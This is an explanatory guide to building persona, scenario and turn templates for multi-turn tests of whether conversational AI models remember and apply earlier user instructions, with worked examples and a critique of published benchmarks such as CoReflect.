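# Persona and scenario templates for testing whether conversational AI remembers earlier instructions

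## What a scripted multi-turn test is and where the method comes from

A scripted multi-turn test measures whether a conversational AI still acts on something the user told it earlier in the conversation. The evaluator plans the user's side in advance, including who the user is, what they want, and what each message is for, while the AI writes its own replies. A message late in the plan tests whether the AI uses the earlier information.

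*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes a case of this kind. A user asks for an Italian restaurant in downtown Chicago for dinner with their girlfriend and mentions in passing that she has nut allergies. After the model helps with restaurants, the user asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, with all the ingredients, but doesn't mention nuts again. The model passes only if all the desserts it suggests are free of nuts.

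An evaluator who reports that the model "remembered" the allergy means only this: the reply respected it.

### The parts of a test

The *tested model* is the AI whose memory the evaluator wants to measure. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. The *target instruction* is the remark about nuts; the term covers preferences and personal needs as well as direct orders. The *recall turn* is the request for desserts. The *distance* is the number of turns or tokens between the target instruction and the recall turn. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

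Such a test usually has an invented user. The *persona* is a structured profile of that user's background, way of talking, and preferred kind of answers. The *scenario* sets out the situation, the task and the criteria for success. Evaluators write the scenario separately from the persona so that they can use one persona in many scenarios. For each combination, a *conversation template* states the purpose of every user turn, called the *turn intent* (for example, "Initiate Core Task" for an opening message). A second language model, the *user simulator*, then writes the user's messages based on the persona, scenario and template.

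A *judge*, also a language model, then scores the replies against a *rubric*, which is a written set of criteria or a written question. For the desserts, the rubric needs only one yes-or-no question, "Do any of the recipes contain nuts?"

A *leak* is anything after the target instruction that reveals its content. If the simulated user mentions nuts again halfway through, or the model repeats the allergy in a reply, the recall turn no longer tests memory of the original remark. The model may also suggest a nut-free dessert by chance, since many desserts contain no nuts. To check for this, the evaluator runs a *control condition*, which is the same conversation with one thing changed, such as leaving out the allergy. If the model offers nut-free desserts just as often in the control, its success in the main test is not evidence of memory. The *recall rate* is the share of recall turns in which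 the reply follows the target instruction.

### What the model has in front of it

A chat model keeps nothing from one turn to the next by itself. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers call Claude is stateless, so the developer sends the full conversation again with every new message. In Anthropic's examples, a first request containing only a short greeting uses 12 input tokens, while a request containing the greeting, Claude's answer and a new question uses 30. Developers can also write the earlier replies themselves, and some tests do this to give every model the same history. OpenAI describes its own interface in much the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation for the developer, but OpenAI still counts all the earlier tokens as input on each turn.

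So on the recall turn, the model receives the remark about nuts again, along with everything else, just before it writes the recipes. Its failure is more like a reader missing a line in an open document than a person forgetting something.

The *context window* limits the size of that document. It is the largest number of tokens that one request can hold, counting both the input and the model's output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit as one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for older ones. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect called "context rot". When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat app may drop the oldest text first or replace the early turns with a summary ("compaction"). The allergy may then be missing from the text the model receives. Evaluators therefore need to know whether they are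 testing a model directly through its programming interface or a product that may drop or summarize earlier turns.

The window also covers only one conversation, and a new chat starts empty, so some products have a separate memory store. OpenAI's 2026 post *Dreaming* traces how ChatGPT's version developed. From April 2024 ChatGPT could save notes, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember", and these notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without such a cue, and the 2026 system builds on it. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats. In a test inside one conversation, the store mostly gets in the way. An account that already holds a note about the nut allergy could pass the dessert test without using the earlier turn, so it makes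 sense to switch the feature off first.

### Three kinds of remembering

The dessert test would be much easier if the user asked, "Does my girlfriend have any allergies?" The model would then only have to *recall a fact* from the conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues deliberately avoid such direct questions. Their test requires the model to *apply a preference*, which means noticing, without being reminded, that an earlier remark is relevant to a new request.

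*Following a standing instruction* means keeping to a rule as the conversation moves on. In another of their cases, a user organising a children's film festival begins by telling the model never to suggest films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Two messages later, the user asks for historical films. The user has made the rule binding for the whole conversation, so the model does not have to work out whether the early message is relevant.

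An evaluator can use the same sentence to test different abilities, depending on the recall turn. "I'm vegetarian" serves as a fact if the later question is what the user doesn't eat, and as a preference if the later request is for a week of dinners.

There is good evidence that these abilities come apart. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, a Chinese-language benchmark from Tencent and Peking University, tested a conversation in which the user mentions owning a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. Grok 4.5, a model from the company xAI, remembered the cat and knew that lilies are poisonous to cats. It still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats. A question about the user's pets would have earned it full marks. (Some of Grok's failures on such tasks were gaps in knowledge, as Ye and colleagues point out, and better memory would not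 cure those.)

OpenAI also scores factual recall and adherence to preferences separately for ChatGPT's memory store. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's 2026 figures as 82.8% for recall and 71.3% for adherence. Those figures measure memory across chats and come from two different sets of questions, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that following preferences is harder than recalling facts.

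### Why single questions miss the failure

A single-turn test puts everything the model needs into one message. The allergy and the request for recipes would appear together, and almost any current model would leave out the nuts. The score would not show whether the model would still do so five turns into a real conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 followed instructions well in a single turn but poorly over several. Ye and colleagues cite a similar drop from *Multi-IF*, a 2024 benchmark that tracks instructions over three turns, in which the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7%.

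Later models still have this problem. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, which run from 12 to 76 turns, the best of 22 model configurations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. With partial credit, it scored 77.2%. These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary chat, because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since.

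### Earlier methods, 2006 to 2024

This section covers only earlier work. The scores are for models no longer considered strong, but most parts of today's tests first appeared in this work.

Simulated users are much older than today's chatbots. From the late 1990s, researchers who built spoken systems for jobs such as flight booking wanted the *dialogue manager*, the component that selects the system's next action, to learn by trial and error, but they had far too few real conversations for that. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) puts the available collections at around a thousand annotated dialogues, while one research group was working with some 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states. A simulated user could supply as many conversations as training required.

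Some early artificial users followed fixed, hand-written rules. Statistical ones took their next move from probabilities estimated on recorded dialogues, and the simplest of these looked at nothing except the system's last move:

P(user's next action | system's last action)

Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated user that says it is flying from New York and then, when asked for its destination, answers New York again. Later designs fixed the user's goal in a table before the conversation began, and one of them also made each action depend on a record of what the user had already mentioned. Scenarios and templates now keep the simulator to a goal in a similar way, but the early simulators were built mainly to train dialogue systems, not to test memory.

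Zhang, Dinan and colleagues introduced written personas in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). They wanted chatbots to have a consistent character, and they listed the lack of long-term memory as a common fault. For their dataset, PersonaChat, crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian". Pairs of workers then acted out these personas in 10,907 conversations. The researchers worried that workers would repeat their personas almost word for word, so that a model could match the wording instead of using the information. A second group of workers therefore rewrote the personas, so that "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

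Using a language model as judge became common with MT-Bench. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. This is a very weak test of memory, because the follow-up refers openly to the reply just before it. Ye and colleagues note that leading models now score above 9 out of 10 on the questions, which leaves too little room to tell them apart. The scoring method has lasted longer. GPT-4, as judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. That result may not hold for long conversations, since the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites evidence that a judge's reliability can drift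 over the rounds of an adversarial exchange.

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes memory as one of its 13 tasks. This task, called *context memory*, requires the model to recall early details to answer the user's current question. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, and five human annotators screened each one. Every tested model received the same prewritten history. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score became the score for the whole conversation. Memory looked easy by this measure, as even the smallest Llama 2 chat model scored 7.64 for context memory, compared with 1.88 for mathematical reasoning. Part of the reason is probably that models had to remember details for only a few turns, since the benchmark's 1,388 dialogues contain 4,208 turns, or about three each.

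### CoReflect

*CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, January 2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines these parts into one procedure. A language model pairs 30 personas with 40 scenarios and rejects the pairs that make no sense, which leaves 953. A *planner* then writes a template for each pair, with 6.85 turns on average. The user simulator holds the conversation with the tested model, and a judge rates it from 1 to 5 on six rubrics and gives its reasons. Another model, the *reflective analyzer*, groups those reasons into recurring patterns, rewrites the rubrics to match, and passes its findings to the planner, which revises the templates for the next round. Li and colleagues ran three rounds. CoReflect grades conversation in general, and none of its six rubrics measures recall alone, but the paper's worked example includes a "Preference Recall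 Turn" that can serve as the starting point for a memory test. The conversations read by human raters averaged between 5,500 and 6,000 tokens, about 3% of a 200,000-token window, so a model that fails to follow a preference at that length still has the user's words in its input.

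## Writing the user persona and the scenario

In CoReflect's test format, the evaluator writes two documents, the persona and the scenario, before planning any turns. A badly chosen persona can ruin a memory test, because a model that can guess a preference from the user's profile can pass without remembering it.

### How the user talks and what the user wants

Every CoReflect persona has an identifier, a role and a language. The role is a few words about background or profession, such as "Senior Developer", and it helps the user simulator work out what the user is likely to know. The remaining fields fall into two groups. The first, "personality", covers the user's own way of talking:

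- *traits*, such as impatient, inquisitive or skeptical
- *tone*, such as formal, sarcastic or friendly
- *verbosity*, from terse to verbose
- *quirks*, such as skipping pleasantries or writing everything in lowercase

The second group, "preferred response style", has fields for tone, verbosity, depth of reasoning (a brief rationale or a step-by-step explanation), engagement (for example, whether the model should ask follow-up questions) and clarity (simple wording or technical precision). Li and colleagues write each test case as a triple (*x*, θ, *s*), where *x* is the user's traits, θ the response preferences and *s* the scenario.

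Tone and verbosity appear in both groups because people don't always want others to talk to them the way they talk themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, ran into this when they built MemPABench, which tests whether personal assistants learn how their users like to be helped. They based four simulated users on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. One of them, "User C", makes long theatrical speeches at work. But when a subordinate explains the origins of a holiday at a staff meeting, the character cuts the explanation off. The researchers let reactions like this outweigh the character's own style, so they recorded a preference for terse answers at work and detailed ones elsewhere. (The evidence for the work setting is thin. After a review, it came down to that one scene.)

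In a memory test, the split also helps the evaluator judge whether the model used an instruction. Suppose a user who writes very short messages asks for short answers. A model that simply matches the length of the user's messages will comply even if it makes no use of the request. If the user writes long messages, matching their length won't produce short answers, so compliance is better evidence that the model used the request. The split also lets the evaluator show the tested model only one half of the persona.

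Some tools use fewer fields. DeepEval is a testing tool for developers, and its guide *Multi-Turn End-to-End Evaluation* uses only a scenario, an expected outcome and a user description. The sample user is a chief executive who wants a VIP ticket to a Coldplay concert. An evaluator can add preferences to the user description, but the format has no separate field for them.

A weakness of adjectives is that the simulator has to decide what an "impatient" person would type. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative by describing the same eight customers in two ways. One version used adjectives, motives and sample phrases. The other set a level (none, low, medium or high) for eight features of the customer's messages: length, questions, hedging, politeness, filler words, capitals, acronyms such as "lol", and how positive or negative the wording was. Ten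 language models then played the customers in conversations with five customer-service agents.

The researchers tested whether the customers differed by comparing the spelling and word patterns of every pair of conversations. They calculated the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A value of 0.5 means the personas can't be told apart, and 1 means they separate perfectly. The average was close to 0.5 when the personas were described with adjectives and rose to a moderate value when they were described with set levels. Most of the models also followed their specified style more closely with set levels.

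Two Gemini models hardly changed, though, and Konnelly and colleagues warn that a persona can follow its specification without sounding natural. The second version also contained rules to suppress the simulator's usual assistant manner, so the levels may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result is a good reason to write "two or three sentences, no greeting, at most one question" in a persona instead of just "terse". An evaluator whose 30 personas sound alike has in effect tested only one user.

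### The situation and the task

A CoReflect scenario has an identifier, a title and a category, followed by these fields:

- *situation description*, a neutral account of the background in the third person
- *core task*, the one thing the user needs to get done
- *turn complexity*, meaning the expected length: short (under 4 turns), medium (5 or 6) or long (7 or more)
- *dialogue flow type*, which records whether the conversation is goal-oriented or open-ended, guides the user through a series of steps, or has user and model create something together
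- *success criteria*, which state what a good result would look like

This format has two small faults worth fixing before reuse. The length bands omit conversations of exactly four turns. The category field offers subjects such as "Work & Productivity" and "Learning & Study", but the experiments sort scenarios by a different list of four categories. Separate fields for subject and category would fix the second fault.

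The four categories differ in what the user wants. In an *instructional* scenario the user wants to learn something, such as how neural networks work, and in an *informational* one they want a fact, such as Brazil's GDP in 2023. In an *operational* scenario they want a finished product, such as a weekly report for a team. In an *interactive* one they want company, support or play, such as a chat about exam nerves. CoReflect has ten scenarios of each kind.

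Operational scenarios are probably the easiest to use in a memory test, because a user's preference is easier to see in a finished document than in a one-line answer about GDP.

The expected length also limits how far apart the target instruction and the recall turn can be. If the user states a preference in the first turn of a three-turn conversation, the recall turn can come at most two turns later. The success criteria should cover only the task, and a separate question should cover recall. Otherwise a judge may pass a reply that completes the task well but ignores the user's preference.

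### A worked example

The persona and scenario below are inventions for illustration. They use CoReflect's fields, plus one extra row for the target instruction.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Persona** | |
| Role | Hospital pharmacist |
| Language | English |
| Traits | Sociable, easily sidetracked |
| Tone | Warm |
| Verbosity | Verbose: 80 to 120 words per message |
| Quirks | Refers to people by first name without saying who they are; apologises for changing her mind |
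| Preferred tone | Direct |
| Preferred verbosity | Concise |
| Preferred reasoning depth | Brief rationale |
| Preferred engagement | Neutral, no follow-up questions |
| Preferred clarity | Simple and clear |
| Target instruction (extra field) | Wants every timetable listed from the last item of the day back to the first |
| **Scenario** | |
| Title | Planning a club's open day |
| Category | Operational |
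| Situation description | A local club has hired a hall for a Saturday to attract new members. The hire runs from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., and eight volunteers have offered to help. |
| Core task | Draw up a timetable for the day and a list of jobs for the volunteers |
| Turn complexity | Long (7 or more turns) |
| Dialogue flow type | Goal-oriented |
| Success criteria | The timetable fits the hire period, and every job has a volunteer |

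The extra row is there because the five style preferences make poor targets. Many models write simply and clearly without being asked, so a simple, clear answer is almost no evidence that the model remembered the preference. Few models would list a timetable backwards unless asked. This preference is also easy to score, since a judge only has to check which item comes first. It is believable too, because some people plan a day by working back from when they have to hand over the keys.

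The scenario doesn't mention the pharmacist or her preference. A student or a retired builder could bring the same task to the model, and the evaluator could give either of them a different target instruction.

### Pairing personas with scenarios

CoReflect combines every persona with every scenario, so 30 personas and 40 scenarios give 1,200 pairs. Some pairs don't make sense, so a language model checks each one. Li and colleagues give the example of a young student tutoring a senior engineer. The prompt describes the model as a "logical reasoning expert", provides the persona's role and the scenario's title and core task, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The check removed the 247 pairs that got a "No" and kept the other 953.

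Each category started with 300 pairs (30 personas times ten scenarios), but the check did not thin them out evenly:

| Category | Pairs kept | Share of the 300 kept | Share of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 215 | 71.7% | 22.6% |
| Instructional | 244 | 81.3% | 25.6% |
| Interactive | 273 | 91.0% | 28.6% |
| Operational | 221 | 73.7% | 23.2% |
| All | 953 | 79.4% | 100% |

One likely reason is that almost anyone might want to chat about their nerves, while many work tasks suit only certain jobs.

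CoReflect's scores are plain averages over all 953 pairs, so interactive conversations count for about 27% more than informational ones (273 against 215). Suppose a model follows the target instruction in 90% of interactive cases, 60% of informational ones and 75% of the other two kinds. If each category counts equally, its recall rate is 75.0%. The plain average is:

(273 × 0.90 + 215 × 0.60 + 244 × 0.75 + 221 × 0.75) / 953 = 75.9%

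A difference of 0.9 points is small, but it could change the ranking of two closely matched models with different strengths. The evaluator can avoid it by averaging the scores within each category and then averaging the four results.

That correction doesn't fix an imbalance between personas. All 30 appear in every category, but the published counts don't show how often. A persona with an unusual job may have lost many more scenarios than one with a common job, and so count for less in the average.

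The mix of personas in a test could matter more than the categories do. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation (2026)* reports on 64,698 simulated conversations with eight user profiles, including a "tech-savvy" and an "error-prone" user. The AI agent reached the user's goal 15.8 percentage points more often with the best profile than with the worst. In a test with only those two profiles, changing an even split to 60:40 would move the average by about 1.6 points. Reaching a goal is a different skill from remembering a preference, so the spread for recall could be larger or smaller. Evaluators can find out by reporting recall for each persona separately.

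The check's prompt also leaves out the situation, the success criteria, the user's language and everything about personality and preferences. The check could approve pairing a user who wants long step-by-step explanations with a scenario in which success means a one-sentence caption. It could also approve pairing the pharmacist with a scenario that never calls for a timetable, so that no turn could test her preference. A memory test therefore needs a second check, using both documents in full, of whether the target instruction will matter later in the conversation.

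Reading a sample of the rejected pairs also helps, because a bare "No" gives no reason. An engineer can also teach violin to a student, for example. If the check rejects pairs just because they are unusual, the remaining users will have tasks that match their jobs, and their preferences may be the easiest to guess.

### Who receives which information

In CoReflect, the user simulator gets the traits, the response preferences, the scenario and the conversation template. The tested model gets only the traits and has to learn the preferences and the task from the conversation. Li and colleagues did this to imitate a commercial chatbot that already has some personal data about its user.

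*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides the whole persona from the tested model. The model gets the public description of the task, any tools it may use and the conversation, so whatever it learns about the user comes from the user's messages. The simulator gets the persona and the facts the user is supposed to know, but not the reference answers or the scoring criteria.

| Information | CoReflect | PersonaChatBench |
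|---|---|---|
| How the user talks | Simulator, tested model, judge | Simulator, auditor of the simulator |
| What the user wants from replies | Simulator, judge | Simulator, judge of needs, auditor |
| Task | Simulator, judge | Tested model (public part), simulator (the user's facts), auditor |
| Scoring criteria | Judge | Judges |

PersonaChatBench's arrangement is safer for a memory test because a model can't infer a preference from a profile it never receives. CoReflect's arrangement is closer to a product with stored user data. An evaluator can still use CoReflect's arrangement to test such a product, but then has to find out how much the traits reveal about the preference.

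PersonaChatBench has 806 tasks in six domains (health, coding, mathematics tutoring, finance, customer service and travel). Deng and colleagues matched personas to each domain rather than crossing every persona with every task and filtering the result. The travel personas, for example, differ in how quickly they decide, how much explanation they want and how far they trust the assistant. Every coding problem uses the same six developer personas. The facts of a task stay fixed while the user changes, so a gap between two users on the same task can't come from one of them having a harder problem.

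Each persona card has a description, a list of traits and one or more needs. The researchers defined every need, and the criteria for meeting it, before any conversation took place. A need counts towards the score only if the user expressed it and the model then had a chance to respond. This rule also suits memory tests. If the simulator leaves out the pharmacist's preference for a backwards timetable, the model never sees it, so the evaluator should exclude the conversation from the recall rate instead of recording a failure.

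For comparison, PersonaChatBench adds a neutral user, who knows the same facts but has no persona card. The simulator's instructions forbid inventing a personality or preferences for this user. In every domain except mathematics, the neutral user and the others start with the same opening question and the same saved first reply.

In the finance tasks, 60% of neutral users stopped after the first reply, compared with 7% of users with a persona, so the two groups differed in more than personality. In a memory test, a user who leaves that early never reaches the recall turn. A template with a fixed number of turns prevents this.

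The persona cards also have a limitation, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Each card combines several traits, so a gap in results between two users can't be traced to a single trait. To test whether a talkative user's preferences are harder to remember, for example, the evaluator would have to copy one card and change only the verbosity.

### When the profile gives the answer away

Suppose the tested model receives the profile of an impatient developer who writes in clipped sentences, and the target instruction is "keep it short". The model may write short answers from the start, in which case a short answer at the recall turn shows only that it made a sensible guess from the profile.

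A language model may know a great deal about famous television characters, so Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the names of people, workplaces and places in each profile, removed the catchphrases, and ran a program to look for any remaining identifying words. They then measured how well a model could guess the preferences without any conversation.

Each of their four users has 14 preferences at work and 14 in private life. Ten of the 14 have two possible settings and four have three, so random guessing is right in

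(10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) / 14 = 45.2%

of cases on average. Four language models guessed all 28 settings for each user, three times over. When the prompt named the character and the show, they were right 53.2% of the time. With the anonymised profile the figure fell to 46.4%, almost the same as with no information about the user (46.2%). Anonymising the profiles had removed nearly all of the advantage.

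This result doesn't rule out a problem with CoReflect's arrangement. The profiles in the guessing test covered occupation, living arrangements and relationships, but not personality or style of speech, which are what CoReflect gives the tested model. The test also had only four users. For two of them, the models did slightly better with the anonymised profile than with no information, and for the other two they did slightly worse.

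The chance level depends on the form of the question. *Know It, Act on It (2026)* asks models 1,000 questions about users' preferences without showing them any of the conversation, and every model scores below 3%. The scores may be low partly because a model with no history can answer "I don't know", while the models in the MemPABench check had to pick a setting every time. The few correct answers mostly involved preferences about emotional support, where a model's usual sympathetic manner happened to fit, or preferences that matched a stereotype of the user. Preferences that ran against the stereotype were the hardest to guess, and GPT-4o-mini got only 1.2% of those right.

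Stereotypes can also distort results when the model has access to the conversation. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, gave each of 1,000 simulated users a mix of stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical preferences. The users revealed these in passing while asking for help with tasks like emails and translations. The tested models did worse on the anti-stereotypical preferences, and the researchers think this is because the models relied partly on assumptions about what such people usually like. If so, a test made up of stereotypical preferences would overstate how much a model remembers.

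*The Personalization Mirage (2026)* offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It measures how often 12 models over-infer, meaning that they attribute traits to a user based on stereotypes or fabrication. The rate was 44.8% for users who fit a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, and it was higher for the first group in all 12 models. But fabrication accounted for most of the over-inference in both groups, so an unusual persona reduces over-inference but doesn't eliminate it.

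Evaluators can borrow two checks that Jiang and colleagues used to screen their material. For stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences, they showed a model the preference alone, asked what kind of person would hold it, and compared the answer with the real persona. They also rejected any question that a model could answer correctly without the conversation history. Only about 30% of their questions passed all the filters, so it makes sense to draft several times as many target instructions as the test needs.

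For the pharmacist, the evaluator could give a model her role and personality, leave out the conversation, and ask whether she would want a timetable to run forwards or backwards. Asking the same question without the profile shows what the model assumes about people in general. If it almost always answers "forwards" in both cases, her profile doesn't reveal the preference. If the profile makes "backwards" noticeably more common, the evaluator should change the preference or withhold the profile. This check takes one question per persona and is far less work than running a full set of control conversations, so the evaluator can use it to reject bad targets early. It doesn't replace the control condition, because the scenario or the wording of the recall turn could also prompt the right answer.

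### Two sets of personas, two rankings

The choice of personas can change which model scores higher. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on their benchmark EYT-Bench with two sets of personas. Each model held 100 conversations of up to ten turns with each set. The first set, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-USA, consists of structured profiles that average 128 tokens and have 18 fields, such as age, education and marital status. The second, from PersonaMem-v2, consists of written descriptions that average 1,042 tokens.

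With the structured profiles, 16 of the 17 models helped the user reach the goal in at least 95% of conversations, so it was almost impossible to rank them. With the longer descriptions, success rates ranged from 52.5% to 90.0%. The models also had to identify the user's underlying motive at each turn from a list of eight, such as stress relief or seeking validation. On this task, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with the structured profiles (36.3% against 34.2%) but far behind with the longer descriptions (15.3% against 41.5%).

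Gong and colleagues hypothesize that the structured profiles leak the answer because their fields hint at the user's motive. Their own figures don't support this very well. A leak should make the structured set easier, but the best score on it was 57.6%, compared with 79.9% on the longer descriptions. In the benchmark's published algorithm, the tested model receives the conversation and a general system prompt but not the persona, so any leak would have to come through the simulated user's messages.

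The two sets differ in length and content as well as format, so other explanations are just as possible. Gong and colleagues describe the second set as drawn from real users' conversations, but Jiang and colleagues report that they expanded short descriptions from PersonaHub, a synthetic collection, and simulated the conversations. The difference between the sets is therefore not one between real and invented people. There is also reason to doubt the goal figures, because the same Gemini model played the users and judged the results.

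The change in ranking still matters to anyone who compares models on recall. All the personas in a comparison should have the same format and roughly the same length, and the evaluator should publish them with the results. It is also worth rewriting a few dozen personas in a second format, with the same facts and target instructions, and rerunning those cases. If the order of the models changes, the first ranking depended partly on how the evaluator wrote the personas.

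## Writing the turns and their intents

Once the persona and scenario are set, the evaluator decides what the user will do in each turn. In CoReflect, a planner model does this, but a person can fill in the same fields by hand.

### Three fields for each turn

Every user turn in a CoReflect template has three fields:

- *turn type*, a broad label such as "Early Turn" or "Normal Turn"
- *turn intent*, a few words on what the user is doing, such as "Request Specific Detail"
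- *instruction for evaluation*, a note on what the turn tests, such as whether the model can explain a sub-process accurately and briefly

None of these fields contains the user's actual words. The simulator writes those during the conversation, once it has the model's previous reply.

Li and colleagues give the simulator the whole template, so it has all three fields for every turn, including the turns still to come. The tested model receives none of them. It is less clear whether the judge receives the notes. The published example presents them as a guide to turn-by-turn evaluation, but the paper lists only the conversation, persona, scenario and rubrics as the judge's inputs. If that list is complete, the simulator gets the notes meant for the judge, but the judge does not.

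In a memory test, the judge has to know which earlier remark the recall turn is about, but the simulator should not know, because it may reveal it.

### The photosynthesis example

CoReflect's worked example pairs a senior developer with a lesson on photosynthesis. The developer is skeptical, impatient and analytical, and writes tersely, uses technical jargon and often challenges the model's accuracy. The scenario calls for a step-by-step explanation of the inputs, outputs and two main stages of photosynthesis, light-dependent and light-independent.

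The last column below is an interpretation, since CoReflect has no field for a turn's part in a memory test.

| Turn | Type | Intent | What the note covers | Part in the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early Turn | Initiate Core Task | A structured overview and "a specific chemical formula as requested" | States the target instruction |
| 2 | Normal Turn | Request Specific Detail | A concise, accurate account of a sub-process involving ATP and NADPH, molecules that carry energy between the stages | Adds distance |
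| 3 | Normal Turn | Challenge for Deeper Detail | Precision about carbon fixation and the enzyme RuBisCO | Adds distance and load |
| 4 | Preference Recall Turn | Request Summary & Recall Preference | Whether the model recalls the preference for the "balanced chemical equation" and summarizes the steps coherently | Tests recall |
| 5 | Normal Turn | Validate Accuracy with Edge Case | A nuanced question about plant physiology, answered without oversimplifying | Checks the model afterwards |

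The recall turn comes three turns after the target instruction. If CoReflect's average conversation is representative, that is roughly 2,500 tokens, which is very little for a current model.

Turns 2 and 3 also give the model difficult material to get right, which is the "load" in the table. They stay on the subject, so a request for a summary in turn 4 seems natural. Turn 5 helps the evaluator interpret a failure in turn 4, because a model that fails turn 4 but answers the edge case well has probably not lost track of the whole conversation. Turn 5 can't change the result of turn 4, though, so an evaluator short of money could cut it.

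Anyone reusing the format will also have to add "Preference Recall Turn" to the schema's list of turn types, because it appears only in the example.

### Why it is a weak memory test

The biggest problem is the choice of target. The balanced equation for photosynthesis is

6CO₂ + 6H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂

and it states the inputs and outputs in one line. A model that summarizes the process is likely to include it whether or not the user ever asked. The conversation makes this even more likely. If the model supplies the equation in turn 1, as requested, the equation is already part of the material it has to summarize in turn 4. It can copy the line from its own reply and ignore the user's preference completely.

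A filter would probably have caught this. For *HorizonBench*, a test of whether models keep up with users' changing preferences, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) gave each candidate question to five models without the conversation history and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. This strict standard favours cases where a model's usual answer is wrong, and they note that a looser threshold lets in easier questions. Even a looser filter would probably reject a photosynthesis summary that passes for containing the equation.

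It is also unclear whether the developer wanted the equation more than once. It is described as "requested" in the note on turn 1 and as an "explicit preference" in the note on turn 4. Someone who asks for an equation at the start of a lesson may only want to see it then. A model could remember the request and still reasonably leave the equation out of the summary because the user already had it. The two notes also refer to different things. C₆H₁₂O₆ is a chemical formula, and a model that supplied only that in turn 1 would have satisfied the first note without producing a balanced equation.

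*PairPref* (2026) handles this uncertainty by testing each preference in two situations with the same request. The preference should guide the answer in one situation, and the model should set it aside in the other. The photosynthesis example has only one situation, which doesn't settle whether the request still applies.

The intent of turn 4, "Request Summary & Recall Preference", is also weak because it doesn't specify who should do the recalling. The simulator could easily take it as an instruction to the user and write, "Summarize the steps, and include the balanced equation like I asked." The model could then include the equation by following the current message, without remembering the earlier instruction.

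That reading would match how "recall" is used in some other research. *StructFlowBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relations between turns into six kinds: follow-up, refinement, recall, expansion, summary and unrelatedness. Recall means that the *user* refers back to something from two or more turns earlier, which a memory test has to avoid. Summary is a separate category for requests to pull together several earlier turns. CoReflect's turn 4 combines recall and summary, so a single low score could mean a forgotten preference or a muddled summary.

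The template mentions the equation only in the notes for turns 1 and 4. The intent of turn 1 is just "Initiate Core Task". If an evaluator hid the notes from the simulator and changed nothing else, the simulated user would have no reason to mention an equation.

### A better turn 1 and turn 4

The simplest fix is to reverse the user's preference. If models tend to put the equation in a summary, asking for *no* equations tests whether they remember the instruction. The draft below keeps the developer, the subject and the request for a summary.

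| Field | Turn 1 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn type (hidden from the simulator) | Early Turn | Preference Recall Turn |
| Turn intent | Start the task and state the rule on equations once | Ask for a summary |
| Exact message | "Explain photosynthesis: inputs, outputs, both main stages. My terminal garbles chemical equations, so describe reactions in words for this whole conversation." | "Summarize the whole process, from inputs to outputs." |
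| Note for the judge (hidden from the simulator) | Does the reply contain a chemical equation, meaning formulas joined by an arrow or an equals sign? | The same question. Score the quality of the summary separately. |

The new wording of turn 1 makes the request a standing instruction. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, counts rules about what to leave out as standing instructions. The developer's reason, the garbled terminal, makes the rule believable and explains why it should last.

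Another advantage of a prohibition is that a model that obeys it in turns 2 and 3 leaves no example to copy, because a reply without an equation looks like any other reply. If the developer had asked for every answer to end with an equation, the model could have copied the pattern from its earlier answers. The model may still repeat the prohibition in its first reply ("Understood, no equations"), and the evaluator should then count the distance from that reply.

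The evaluator fixes the wording of both messages because a careless paraphrase could ruin either one. The simulator still writes turns 2, 3 and 5. It has the conversation so far, including turn 1, so the intents for turns 2 and 3 should include an instruction not to mention equations or the terminal.

The judge's question also appears in turn 1, so that the evaluator can distinguish a model that forgot the rule from one that never followed it. A model that writes an equation in its first reply, right after the user asks for none, hasn't forgotten the rule, so the evaluator should report that conversation separately.

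Even with this draft, a very brief summary might contain no equation by chance, and the evaluator needs a control condition to measure how often that happens. To test whether the model can apply a preference instead of a standing instruction, the evaluator can remove the words "for this whole conversation" and keep the remark about the terminal.

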